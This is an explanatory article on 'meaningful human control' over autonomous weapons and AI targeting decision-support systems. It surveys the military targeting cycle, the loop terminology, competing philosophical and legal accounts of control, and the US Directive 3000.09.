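# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and AI-enabled targeting

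## How targets are chosen and where people can intervene

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of force in war. It requires people to have enough understanding of an attack, time to consider it, power over it and responsibility for it, though governments and scholars dispute how much is enough. The debate began with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. It now also covers targeting decision-support systems, software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for people who then decide whether to attack.

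Armed forces had a process for choosing and attacking targets long before autonomous weapons and AI-enabled targeting existed, and both technologies are used within it. An attack usually involves several decisions. Someone sets the aims of the campaign, analysts pick out a building or a vehicle, a lawyer advises, a commander approves, a crew fires, and other analysts study the damage. Anyone asking whether people control the use of force needs to specify which of these decisions they mean.

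### The rules for every attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs the whole process. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

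Weapons have no legal duties under international humanitarian law, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that because states and armed groups are abstract entities, the law can work only through human decisions and actions. Some of the rules on precautions expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but on the ICRC's reading a person must judge whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgement.

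### The planned cycle

The targeting cycle is the military sequence that runs from setting aims to assessing results. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), gives a detailed public account of it, but is no longer current. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 and has not published it. Bloomberg journalists saw internal documents, and Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed their main finding that a human operator starts every action under the earlier rules, while under the new text AI is expected to start some steps with a human supervising. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets by themselves.

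The 2018 cycle has six phases, and staff may work on several at once. In the first, the joint force commander sets objectives and issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, how certain an identification has to be, what actions are allowed, and who else may validate targets or approve the target list. These are the earliest limits a person can set, and they apply to all later work.

The second step is target development, in which analysts study the enemy as a set of systems, such as an air defence network or a fuel industry, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. Each candidate gets an electronic folder. When there is a high risk of mistaking what a place is for, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the candidate, but their answer is not binding. A validation board then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules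 of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire). This is the first yes-or-no decision on an individual target. Validated targets go onto a target list or, if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions, onto a restricted list. Hospitals, schools and neutral embassies belong on a separate no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing even one seemingly isolated target can make the rest of a list ineffective.

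In the third phase, staff match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property. The estimate helps the commander judge proportionality but may not replace that judgement. The decision to authorise a strike that may kill civilians must not come "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the level of concern about a target exceeds a threshold set for the region, staff refer it to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

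Formal approval comes in the fourth phase. The commander receives a draft list in order of priority and can approve, reject or change it, after which orders go out to the units. This is the most senior approval in the cycle, but it is also one of the furthest from the raw intelligence, because targeting staff condense each folder into a brief and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan.

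In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out their missions. Staff check whether each target still serves the commander's aims and whether they have located it accurately, and they can divert or cancel the mission. In the sixth phase, analysts assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. Nobody can stop the attack at that stage, but a person can review it and correct the next one.

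The Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrate the phases, in order, with an operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. The task force prioritized a target for a lethal strike, and analysts tracked it until they found a pattern in its movements. Radio broadcasts told civilians to avoid activities in the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village, staff used imagery to assess the likely collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to fire. The attackers counted eight enemy dead. US officers wrote the account for an artillery magazine, so it is better evidence of the order of the steps than of who the eight were.

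### When a target appears at short notice

Deliberate planning of a day's air sorties follows a decades-old 72-hour timeline, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is too slow for a target such as a missile launcher that drives out of a shed. For such cases, the US manual has a faster process called dynamic targeting, which usually takes place within the current 24-hour period. It has six steps and runs inside the fifth phase of the larger targeting cycle.

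| Step | What staff do | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect something that may be a target | Pursue it, leave it to the planned cycle, keep looking, drop it, or put it on the no-strike list |
| Fix | Confirm its identity and exact position; estimate how long it will stay exposed | Accept or reject the identification |
| Track | Keep it under observation | Redirect sensors, or return to an earlier step if they lose it |
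| Target | Check the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list; estimate civilian harm; choose a weapon | Approve or refuse the attack |
| Engage | Send the order and attack | Change or halt the attack if the situation changes |
| Assess | Take a first look at the result | Recommend another attack, or review what went wrong |

The standards for intelligence in a rapid attack are formally the same as in the planned cycle, but staff may know less about the target before they attack. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of the steps in the table almost at once, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". They advise commanders to make up for the lost time by deciding as much as possible beforehand, so people make many of the judgements in a rapid attack before anyone has seen the target. The commander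 sets out priorities and tolerable risk, staff rehearse, and the commander delegates authority to attack to whichever lower post has the best information. In a major war, a commander may also accept more risk to civilians to hit a target such as a chemical weapon quickly.

NATO (2016) adopted a similar cycle, but Italy entered a reservation about when positive identification must take place. In Italy's view, only dynamic targeting always requires it during the execution phase.

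### Three kinds of system

A remotely operated weapon changes the targeting cycle little. The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an operator largely piloted the earlier versions remotely and gave up control only for the final dive. The drone could keep following its target if the radio link failed, but a person had picked that target.

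A targeting decision-support system helps find and describe targets, but a person still approves the attack. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which presents information on a digital map. US forces use it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In the simplest case, the software marks a vehicle as a probable rocket launcher, and an officer examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the proposal. The number and speed of proposals can rise even if every approval step stays in place. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one effort to produce proposals faster.

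The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is an autonomous weapon system, a loitering munition that searches for radar transmissions. A crew launches it towards an area, and it attacks when it detects an enemy radar, without anyone approving that particular target. The commander judges the type of target, the place and the time before launch. Rapid targeting had already moved much of the decision-making earlier, and an autonomous weapon moves the choice of the individual target earlier too.

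The ICRC distinguishes these cases by function. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, named selecting and attacking targets as the "critical functions" and treated a weapon as autonomous if it performs both without human intervention. The ICRC has since described the mechanism in more detail. After a person activates the weapon, sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or some other signal. The weapon applies force when the readings match a target profile, the set of readings that makes it treat something as a target. The user therefore cannot determine the specific target in advance, as the ICRC (2026) points out. The United Nations drafts of 2026 use a similar definition.

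A definition by function does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons set off by a footstep. It excludes weapons that only have sophisticated navigation or lock on to a target that a person has chosen, which is why the Switchblade as described above falls outside it. It also excludes decision-support software, which the ICRC treats as a separate danger. The definition does include weapons that hardly anyone objects to, such as the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. Most autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC worries that this is changing as militaries invest in swarms and in weapons that search for a wider range of targets.

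Just Security describes a case in which it is hard to say whether the commander or the software selected the targets. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. US policy allows a person to select a group of targets and leave the rest to the weapon. By the time the swarm arrives, however, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, whether the commander selected those tanks depends on how broad a human choice can be and still count as a choice of target.

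### In, on and out of the loop

Politicians and officers often describe people's role in these decisions by referring to "the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains that this is a metaphor for a decision-making process. A person in the loop has to act before the weapon can attack. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, but the attack goes ahead if they do nothing. When people are out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone approving or supervising it.

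The hardware alone does not determine which of these applies. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts that person in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone, and militaries can change that choice between missions.

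Terms such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position but not how good their control is. An officer who has ten seconds for each proposal and sees only a dot on a map and a score is in the loop. A commander who sends a Harpy for half an hour over a stretch of sea where the only radars belong to enemy warships is out of the loop once the weapon is flying, yet may have a much better idea of what it will hit. When Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, called for "a very strong human in the loop", he needed the words "very strong" to specify more than the person's position.

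Supervision is also of little use if the operator learns of an attack only after it is over. In a paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2019) called on-the-loop supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate, an absolute minimum, and added that the design must allow meaningful and timely intervention. The loop metaphor also leaves unclear which steps a person controls, since an operator may approve only the final step after software has found the target and fixed its position.

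### Where the phrase came from

Concern about losing human control over weapons predates the phrase "meaningful human control". In September 2009 four academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which has no connection with the Red Cross. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed that states discuss banning armed autonomous machines. A year later the group held a workshop in Berlin, where a majority of participants voted for what became known as the Berlin Statement, and 21 signed it. The statement warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force and the conduct of war, and demanded that at least one person be responsible and legally accountable for every decision to use force. It allowed exceptions where automation "has long been customary", which could include some of the defensive systems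 then in service.

The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a commentary on British policy, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The organisation is named after Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Governments carry out this check, called an "Article 36 review", on their own weapons, and the organisation has no part in it. In *Autonomous Weapons*, the organisation calls for a further measure, a treaty that bans unacceptable autonomous weapons and guarantees meaningful human control over the rest.

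The phrase "meaningful human control" reached diplomats through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its members, now 128, agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Other United Nations bodies also took up the subject, but the CCW became the main venue (Sauer, 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). Article 36 wrote briefing papers for the delegates. At the first informal meeting of experts, held in Geneva in May 2014, many states welcomed meaningful human control as a useful basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work. After two more such meetings, the members decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts text on lethal autonomous weapons. Like the CCW, the GGE works by consensus, so a single government can hold up an agreement.

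Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, but delegates began to use the phrase without saying what people were to control. UNIDIR observed in 2014 that it might be the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Control in the military sense covers gathering intelligence, identifying the target, weighing proportionality and deciding to attack. UNIDIR also asked whether meaningful human control is equally necessary at each of these stages.

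## Philosophical and legal accounts of meaningful human control

How much control an attack needs, and at which stage, depends on what the control is for. A lawyer may want someone to apply the law of armed conflict to the facts of the attack, while a philosopher may want someone to be responsible for the deaths. Writers with different purposes set different requirements, which conflict even over weapons that armed forces already use.

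### Control over each attack

In 2013 the organisation Article 36 asked for adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. It gave the diplomats in Geneva a much fuller account in 2016, so the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is only partly fair in complaining that the organisation said little after 2013 about what these requirements involved.

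The account starts from two premises. It is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no control in any substantive sense. So some control is necessary and it has to be substantial. "Meaningful" is the organisation's word for that threshold. It divides control into four elements:

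- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** Users can understand how the weapon works, and if it fails, it does so without causing the outcomes they want to avoid.
- **Accurate information** about the outcome the commander seeks, the technology and the context. The user needs to know which objects match the target profile (including objects nobody means to hit), how large the blast will be and whether civilians are present.
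- **Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.** Information goes out of date, so a weapon that operates for a long time may need some means of stopping it.
- **Accountability**, for the commander and also for the people who make and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

All four come in degrees. Article 36 does not say how much of each is enough, but it does say that, in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer operation reduces control. The result becomes harder to predict because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change. A large stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

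The legal part of the argument depends on what counts as an "attack". Under humanitarian law, people are expected to judge a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. Article 36 infers that a machine may not set its own military objective, or go on from one attack to the next, without a new human judgement. A person does not have to approve every shot, since one attack may include several strikes on several objects. The worry is that, with autonomy, "an attack" will come to mean a whole operation, and one broad judgement at the start will replace many specific ones.

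The scattering tank formation in the drone swarm case raises this problem. A single judgement may reasonably cover all the vehicles while they are in a bounded area that the commander knows, but at some point, as they spread out, it becomes too general to count. Article 36 concedes that existing law does not specify that point, so it wants states to negotiate the matter rather than leave it to each country's own weapon reviews. Such reviews assess whether attacks with a new weapon would be lawful, which is of little help if the weapon has changed what counts as an attack.

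### What today's weapons have in common

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a think tank paper from the Center for a New American Security, starts from how people controlled the weapons then in use rather than from legal concepts. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have a few seconds to decide, sees only what sensors and processors present, and leaves the missile's guidance to a computer. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second. At least 30 countries at the time had defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or planes by themselves while a person supervises. Horowitz and Scharre regard the human control in all these cases as meaningful.

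One account contrasts a pilot with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but the control is "far from meaningful". The pilot also reacts to a machine's signal, but combines it with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether this particular shot is lawful and appropriate.

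They derive three components of meaningful human control from this comparison: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; operators have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context; and designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the armed forces have trained its operators. These components are meant to keep people legally accountable and morally responsible, and to prevent a weapon that is lawful when it works from doing great harm when it malfunctions.

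The list does not include the ability to recall a weapon after launch, which ICRAC demanded in a 2014 statement along with time for deliberation and "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre answer that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. If hardly any weapon in history has met a definition, that definition is of little help in identifying what is new about autonomy.

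This is a strong reply to ICRAC, but a rock lands within seconds, while a munition that may be just as impossible to recall can fly for an hour, leaving far longer for the facts on the ground to change. The method is also limited because a standard drawn from what armed forces already do can hardly show that their practice is inadequate. CNAS (2015) was careful about this in Geneva, where it told delegates that the components help to explain control over non-autonomous weapons and left open whether the CCW should adopt the concept at all.

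Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether control belongs with the commander who writes the rules of engagement, the officer who orders one attack, or the engineers who design the weapon. They do not decide whether meaningful human control is just a way of complying with existing law or a new rule, which could prohibit a weapon even if someone could use it lawfully under existing law.

Their hope that control will secure accountability has met a legal objection. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Crootof imagines a well-trained operator who makes an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, which then unforeseeably commits what amounts to a serious violation of the law. Although all the components of control are present and it is clear who was in charge, no one can be convicted, because international criminal law punishes wilful conduct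 and nobody acted wilfully. Crootof proposes a separate regime of "war torts" to establish the fault of states and compensate victims.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes an account of responsibility from the philosophy of free will and applies it to machines. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, accept that this is a reason to go out, and still be unable to move, because the mechanism does not respond to the reason. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but the reasons are another person's. The paper treats a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turns the two requirements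 into conditions called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain knowledge. Suppose that a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks this fact if two conditional statements are true:

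- If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.
- If children were not present, the system would not indicate that they were.

A good record is not enough, because these statements also cover situations that have never occurred. In the paper's example, an image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The paper accepts that people will have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, and does not ask for perfection.

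Meaningful human control requires that the commander's beliefs track the facts and that the weapon's behaviour track the commander's reasons. If those reasons changed, for example because people thought to be children proved to be young men carrying explosives, the weapon's behaviour would have to change too.

The tracing condition concerns the people who design or use a weapon. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but we hold the driver responsible because the crash traces back to an earlier, sober decision to drink. In the same way, a weapon's conduct must trace back to at least one of these people who understands both what the weapon can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the weapon's limits exactly but think its use is the commander's business, and the commander accepts responsibility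 but overestimates the weapon, then no one has both kinds of understanding and no one is in a position to prevent an accident.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that existing autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition if they start attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment, because they cannot tell civilians who seem to be taking part in armed resistance from other civilians. It is also doubtful that they meet the tracing condition. Mark Roorda had argued that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures has enough control, even if nobody takes part in the final stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply with a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before launch, including the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the chance that the enemy will tamper with its software, and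 whether staff could switch it off at once. A general may be unable to assess all this even if a procedure requires it.

On this account, future weapons might meet both conditions. Its proponents also accept the uncomfortable implication that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the intended result, has meaningful human control. The weapon served the commander's reasons, bad as they were, and the commander is clearly to blame. Meaningful human control is therefore necessary for acceptable use, but not sufficient.

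Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, objects that the tracking condition is too strict. He compares a weapon to an office thermostat. If a colleague coming to a meeting will fall ill in a cold room, Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat cannot detect that reason. If he forgets about his colleague and the room stays cold, he is at fault, but he never lost control of the thermostat. He adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons, and that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun even though he uses it criminally.

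The thermostat is a weaker objection than it seems. The unlawful attack shows that a system can track its user's actual reasons even when they are the wrong ones, and if that is enough, the thermostat meets the condition. But the condition is then easy to meet. If a weapon must instead respond to the reasons its user ought to have, few machines of any kind will meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition does not settle whose reasons count, and that people can disagree about which are relevant. Later work, including Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), has tried to make the framework more usable, and engineers have derived design properties from it.

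### Different levels for different weapons

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini stopped looking for a single formula for meaningful human control. They thought existing proposals were too loose or too strict. The Dutch government had proposed that humans exercise control when planning an attack, which may suit a fixed target whose position is known but not targets that appear later. Others wanted to apply the same strict procedure to every weapon, including those that only shoot down rockets.

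A person, in their view, has three jobs: to act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, to be answerable if it breaks the law, and to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. How closely that person must be involved varies. They use five levels, adapted from a scale by Noel Sharkey, one of ICRAC's founders:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
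2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks within the mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions by setting rules for which level is enough for a given kind of weapon, place and task. Level 4 might be enough for a purely defensive system such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people have already chosen during planning, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 3 would also be the minimum for weapons aimed at people in places without civilians, such as the border strip between the two Koreas, so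 that someone can check whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm makes a weapon less predictable and is always a reason to use level 1 or 2.

The proposal has a practical advantage over the others because an official could look up which level of control a weapon requires. It also puts the burden on governments that want more autonomy, since any weapon without an agreed exception falls under the default. But the levels have the same weakness as the loop terms, because the person at level 3 could just be pressing a button when a light comes on. To address this, the proposal adds duties of training and design. Operators must learn where the system fails, and the system must give them information they can understand and explain why it proposes a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that the more advanced learning systems could not yet do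 this well.

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* tries to combine these accounts. It starts with awareness of the weapon and the surroundings, which informs the choice of weapon and the limits on where it operates. Awareness and limits together make prediction possible, and accountability depends on all of these. The combination shows how much the accounts share, but they still disagree about recall after launch and about who must approve what.

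### Is autonomous control already human control?

A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not speak for the organisation, argues that autonomous weapons do not take control away from people. It was written after a roundtable in Melbourne in March 2018. An autonomous weapon is a computer that runs software written by people, and barring malfunctions, that software determines when the weapon attacks and how it reacts to changes around it. On this view, the choice is between a decision that someone makes live and a process that someone specified earlier and a machine carries out, so a commander who uses the weapon is not handing the decision to a rival decision-maker.

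The post concedes that the human decision may become broader and more like a policy, with the details left to the software. But it holds that the law applies as before, and that meaningful human control means using whatever measures, human or technical, will keep the operation within the commander's intent and within legal and ethical limits. Sometimes that will take a good deal of direct human involvement and sometimes none after launch. On this view, people who want a human present for other reasons, such as the dignity of those under attack, should argue for that as a requirement separate from control.

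One reader asked how programmers could control a machine that keeps learning after they finish. The reply was that developers would have to restrict in advance what the weapon can learn and verify that it stays within those limits, but that it was an open question whether each new behaviour would need its own legal review. Article 36 raises a different objection, which would apply even to software that never learns. It argues that programming legal judgement into a machine is an "abrogation of human legal agency" because the law requires people to judge case by case.

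The deflationary view is right that a weapon is not an agent with purposes of its own, and it usefully corrects talk of machines that "decide who lives and dies". But if autonomous control is always human control, a landmine is under human control years after the soldier who buried it has gone home. The word "human" then excludes nothing, and any limit has to come from the word "meaningful". The remaining dispute is about what people can know when they program a weapon. A programmer can write a rule about hospitals, but proportionality also depends on facts the programmer cannot know in advance, such as whether a clinic opened last week beside the target and how much the target matters to this week's campaign.

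Wood tries to close this gap by relying on the commander, who sets limits shortly before launch. Some limits are physical, since a weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Others concern the place, the time and the target profile. He describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell a tank from a car but perhaps not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. On this view, a weapon that nobody can influence after launch may still be an extension of its user's will. The argument depends on commanders acting in good faith and on the weapon not learning in the field.

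Wood also accuses Article 36 and others of proposing a "ban in disguise", since requiring direct control over every attack would prohibit defensive systems that have been in use for decades. The charge fits ICRAC's 2014 statement fairly well but Article 36's position less well, because Article 36 does not ask for live approval of each strike.

A middle position spreads control over the weapon's whole life. According to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, developers exercise judgement when they choose training data and design the screen, commanders when they limit the area, duration and targets, and operators when they guide, observe or stop the weapon. Operators may have the least control of the three, because they tire, trust the machine too much or cannot keep up with it. This position gives a more realistic picture of where people make choices than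 considering only the final button press. But when many people share responsibility, there may be no single person who both understands the weapon and feels answerable for it, which is the danger identified by tracing.

### One munition, five verdicts

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, similar to the Harpy, to spend an hour searching 100 square kilometres of enemy-held land for air-defence radars. It dives on the first signal that matches its target profile, and nobody can recall it. Engineers have tested it and the commander has trained with it. That morning's intelligence showed that the area had two enemy radars, a few villages and no civilian radars.

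The table shows how each account's criteria apply to this mission and to two variants. In the first variant, the area is only one square kilometre of empty land around a radar that analysts have already located. In the second, the area stays large and the target profile also includes people.

| Account | 100 km², radars only | 1 km² around a known radar | 100 km², people included |
|---|---|---|---|
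| Article 36 | Doubtful: the commander knows too little about what will surround the target | Probably yes | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if the intelligence is good enough to judge lawfulness | Yes | No: the commander cannot know who will match the profile |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing yes, tracking no | Yes | Tracing yes, tracking no |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No, unless states agree on an exception | No, unless states agree on an exception | No |
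| Deflationary view (ICRC blog) | Yes, if tests show that it will stay within the law and the commander's intent | Yes | Only if tests show that it spares civilians and the wounded |

Much of the disagreement over the original mission comes from what can happen during the hour. If the search area is a square with sides of ten kilometres, a lorry carrying a radar at 40 kilometres an hour can cross it in fifteen minutes and park beside a village clinic. The munition would detect the same signal as before and attack. The system therefore fails the tracking condition, because it does not respond to the commander's reason to hold back. Horowitz and Scharre can accept the launch because they ask what the commander knew when deciding. Even by their standard, though, a commander who knows that the radars are mobile and the villages inhabited may not have enough information.

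Shrinking the area to an empty square kilometre helps because it removes situations the munition cannot recognise, such as a radar parked beside a clinic, even though the sensor is no better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars, which people can keep under control by giving them lanes without pedestrians. Only Amoroso and Tamburrini still object. They might treat the located radar as a planned target, but even then they would want someone to approve the attack at level 3.

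In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. These can partly make up for one another. If a munition searches 100 square kilometres for only five minutes, for example, a lorry can travel little more than three kilometres in that time, so a map updated just before the search is still roughly right. A shorter flight or a smaller area helps much less when the target profile includes people, because the problem is then one of discernment. A radar that transmits on a military frequency is nearly always a military object, but a human shape may be a farmer, or a soldier who surrendered only a second ago.

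The verdicts also depend on assumptions in the example, such as the commander's understanding of the munition. Conceptual analysis can show that a standard requires this understanding, that two requirements conflict, or that a definition would prohibit Iron Dome. But finding out whether a tired commander with forty other decisions to make that night understands the munition requires observing people using these systems or examining past failures.

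### Is the phrase too vague to use?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published the criticism that "meaningful" is too vague to be of any practical use. Some people take it to mean a hand directly on the trigger, while others think an engineer who codes part of the targeting software has exercised some control and the weapon can then act alone. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude". Other critics say that complex systems make such control impossible under any definition.

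Article 36 replies to critics that "meaningful" is a placeholder that states need to define through negotiation, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until they did so. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the phrase "meaningful human control" with "constructive ambiguity", which may help governments with different positions talk to each other.

Crootof makes the fullest case for vagueness. States often find it easier to accept a general principle and work out its meaning later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty. Weapons law already contains two similarly vague rules, which prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rules clearly settle the extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about those in between.

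In her own example, the general rule against indiscriminate weapons did not settle a dispute over anti-personnel landmines. Campaigners said the mines were already unlawful because they are indiscriminate, and the United States answered that "smart" mines, which deactivate themselves, were not. Other states negotiated a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States did not join.

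To limit the vagueness of meaningful human control, Crootof proposes that states' interpretations of it must not weaken the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. A strict reading might favour a crewed bomber over a precision-guided munition because a person is closer to the attack, even if the munition would kill fewer civilians. Crootof would reject any definition that increases human control but puts civilians and soldiers in more danger. This constrains strict readings, but not lax ones that merely repeat the existing rules.

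The table gives some support to both sides. The accounts disagree about the original mission, which is the kind a commander would need guidance on. But they all rule out the munition that hunts for people across inhabited land, unless tests could show something that no present sensor makes likely, and they all rule out the person who presses a button when a bulb lights up. So the phrase "meaningful human control" does exclude some cases, and states could agree on those exclusions before they settle the rest.

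More detailed lists of what meaningful human control requires have not ended the argument. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) examines the elements that states gave the United Nations Secretary-General in 2024, including the ability to interrupt or deactivate a weapon. Many munitions cannot be recalled once activated, though it is fairly easy to identify who activated them. A system that plans whole operations raises harder questions, yet the same list applies to both. The article concludes that "meaningful human control" works better as a guide for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test for use in battle.

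Others would replace the phrase "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes its title as the new term, and the drafters in Geneva have moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks they probably did so because some states found the older phrase too politicised. Article 36 considered "appropriate" among other alternatives in 2016 and predicted that states would have to answer the same question whichever word they chose.

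## What national policies promise about human control

Governments that use the same words in their policies can promise different things. A statement that people will remain in control may be an order to soldiers, a requirement for engineers or just a prediction. It helps to check the verb first, then who has to obey the statement, which systems it covers, who can waive it, and whether it is a law or a policy that a minister can change. The United States has published the most detailed policy, which promises less than people often assume.

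### The American directive

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), took effect in November 2012, and the current one, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023), replaced it in January 2023. Scharre led the working group that drafted the first version (Scharre, 2023). His co-author Michael Horowitz, who was running the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the current version came out, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

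The central requirement is that weapons be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The duty falls mainly on the people who design, test and buy weapons. Because a weapon only has to allow judgement, it can meet the requirement even if nobody approves the individual target, as long as a commander is able to exercise judgement when using it. A separate provision requires those who authorise, direct or carry out an attack to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, most of which they would have to do anyway.

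Other provisions are more specific. A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. The 2012 version mentioned only time, so the revision deals more directly with weapons that roam. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and see which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and the armed services must certify that operators have been trained. Designers must also minimise failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible risk.

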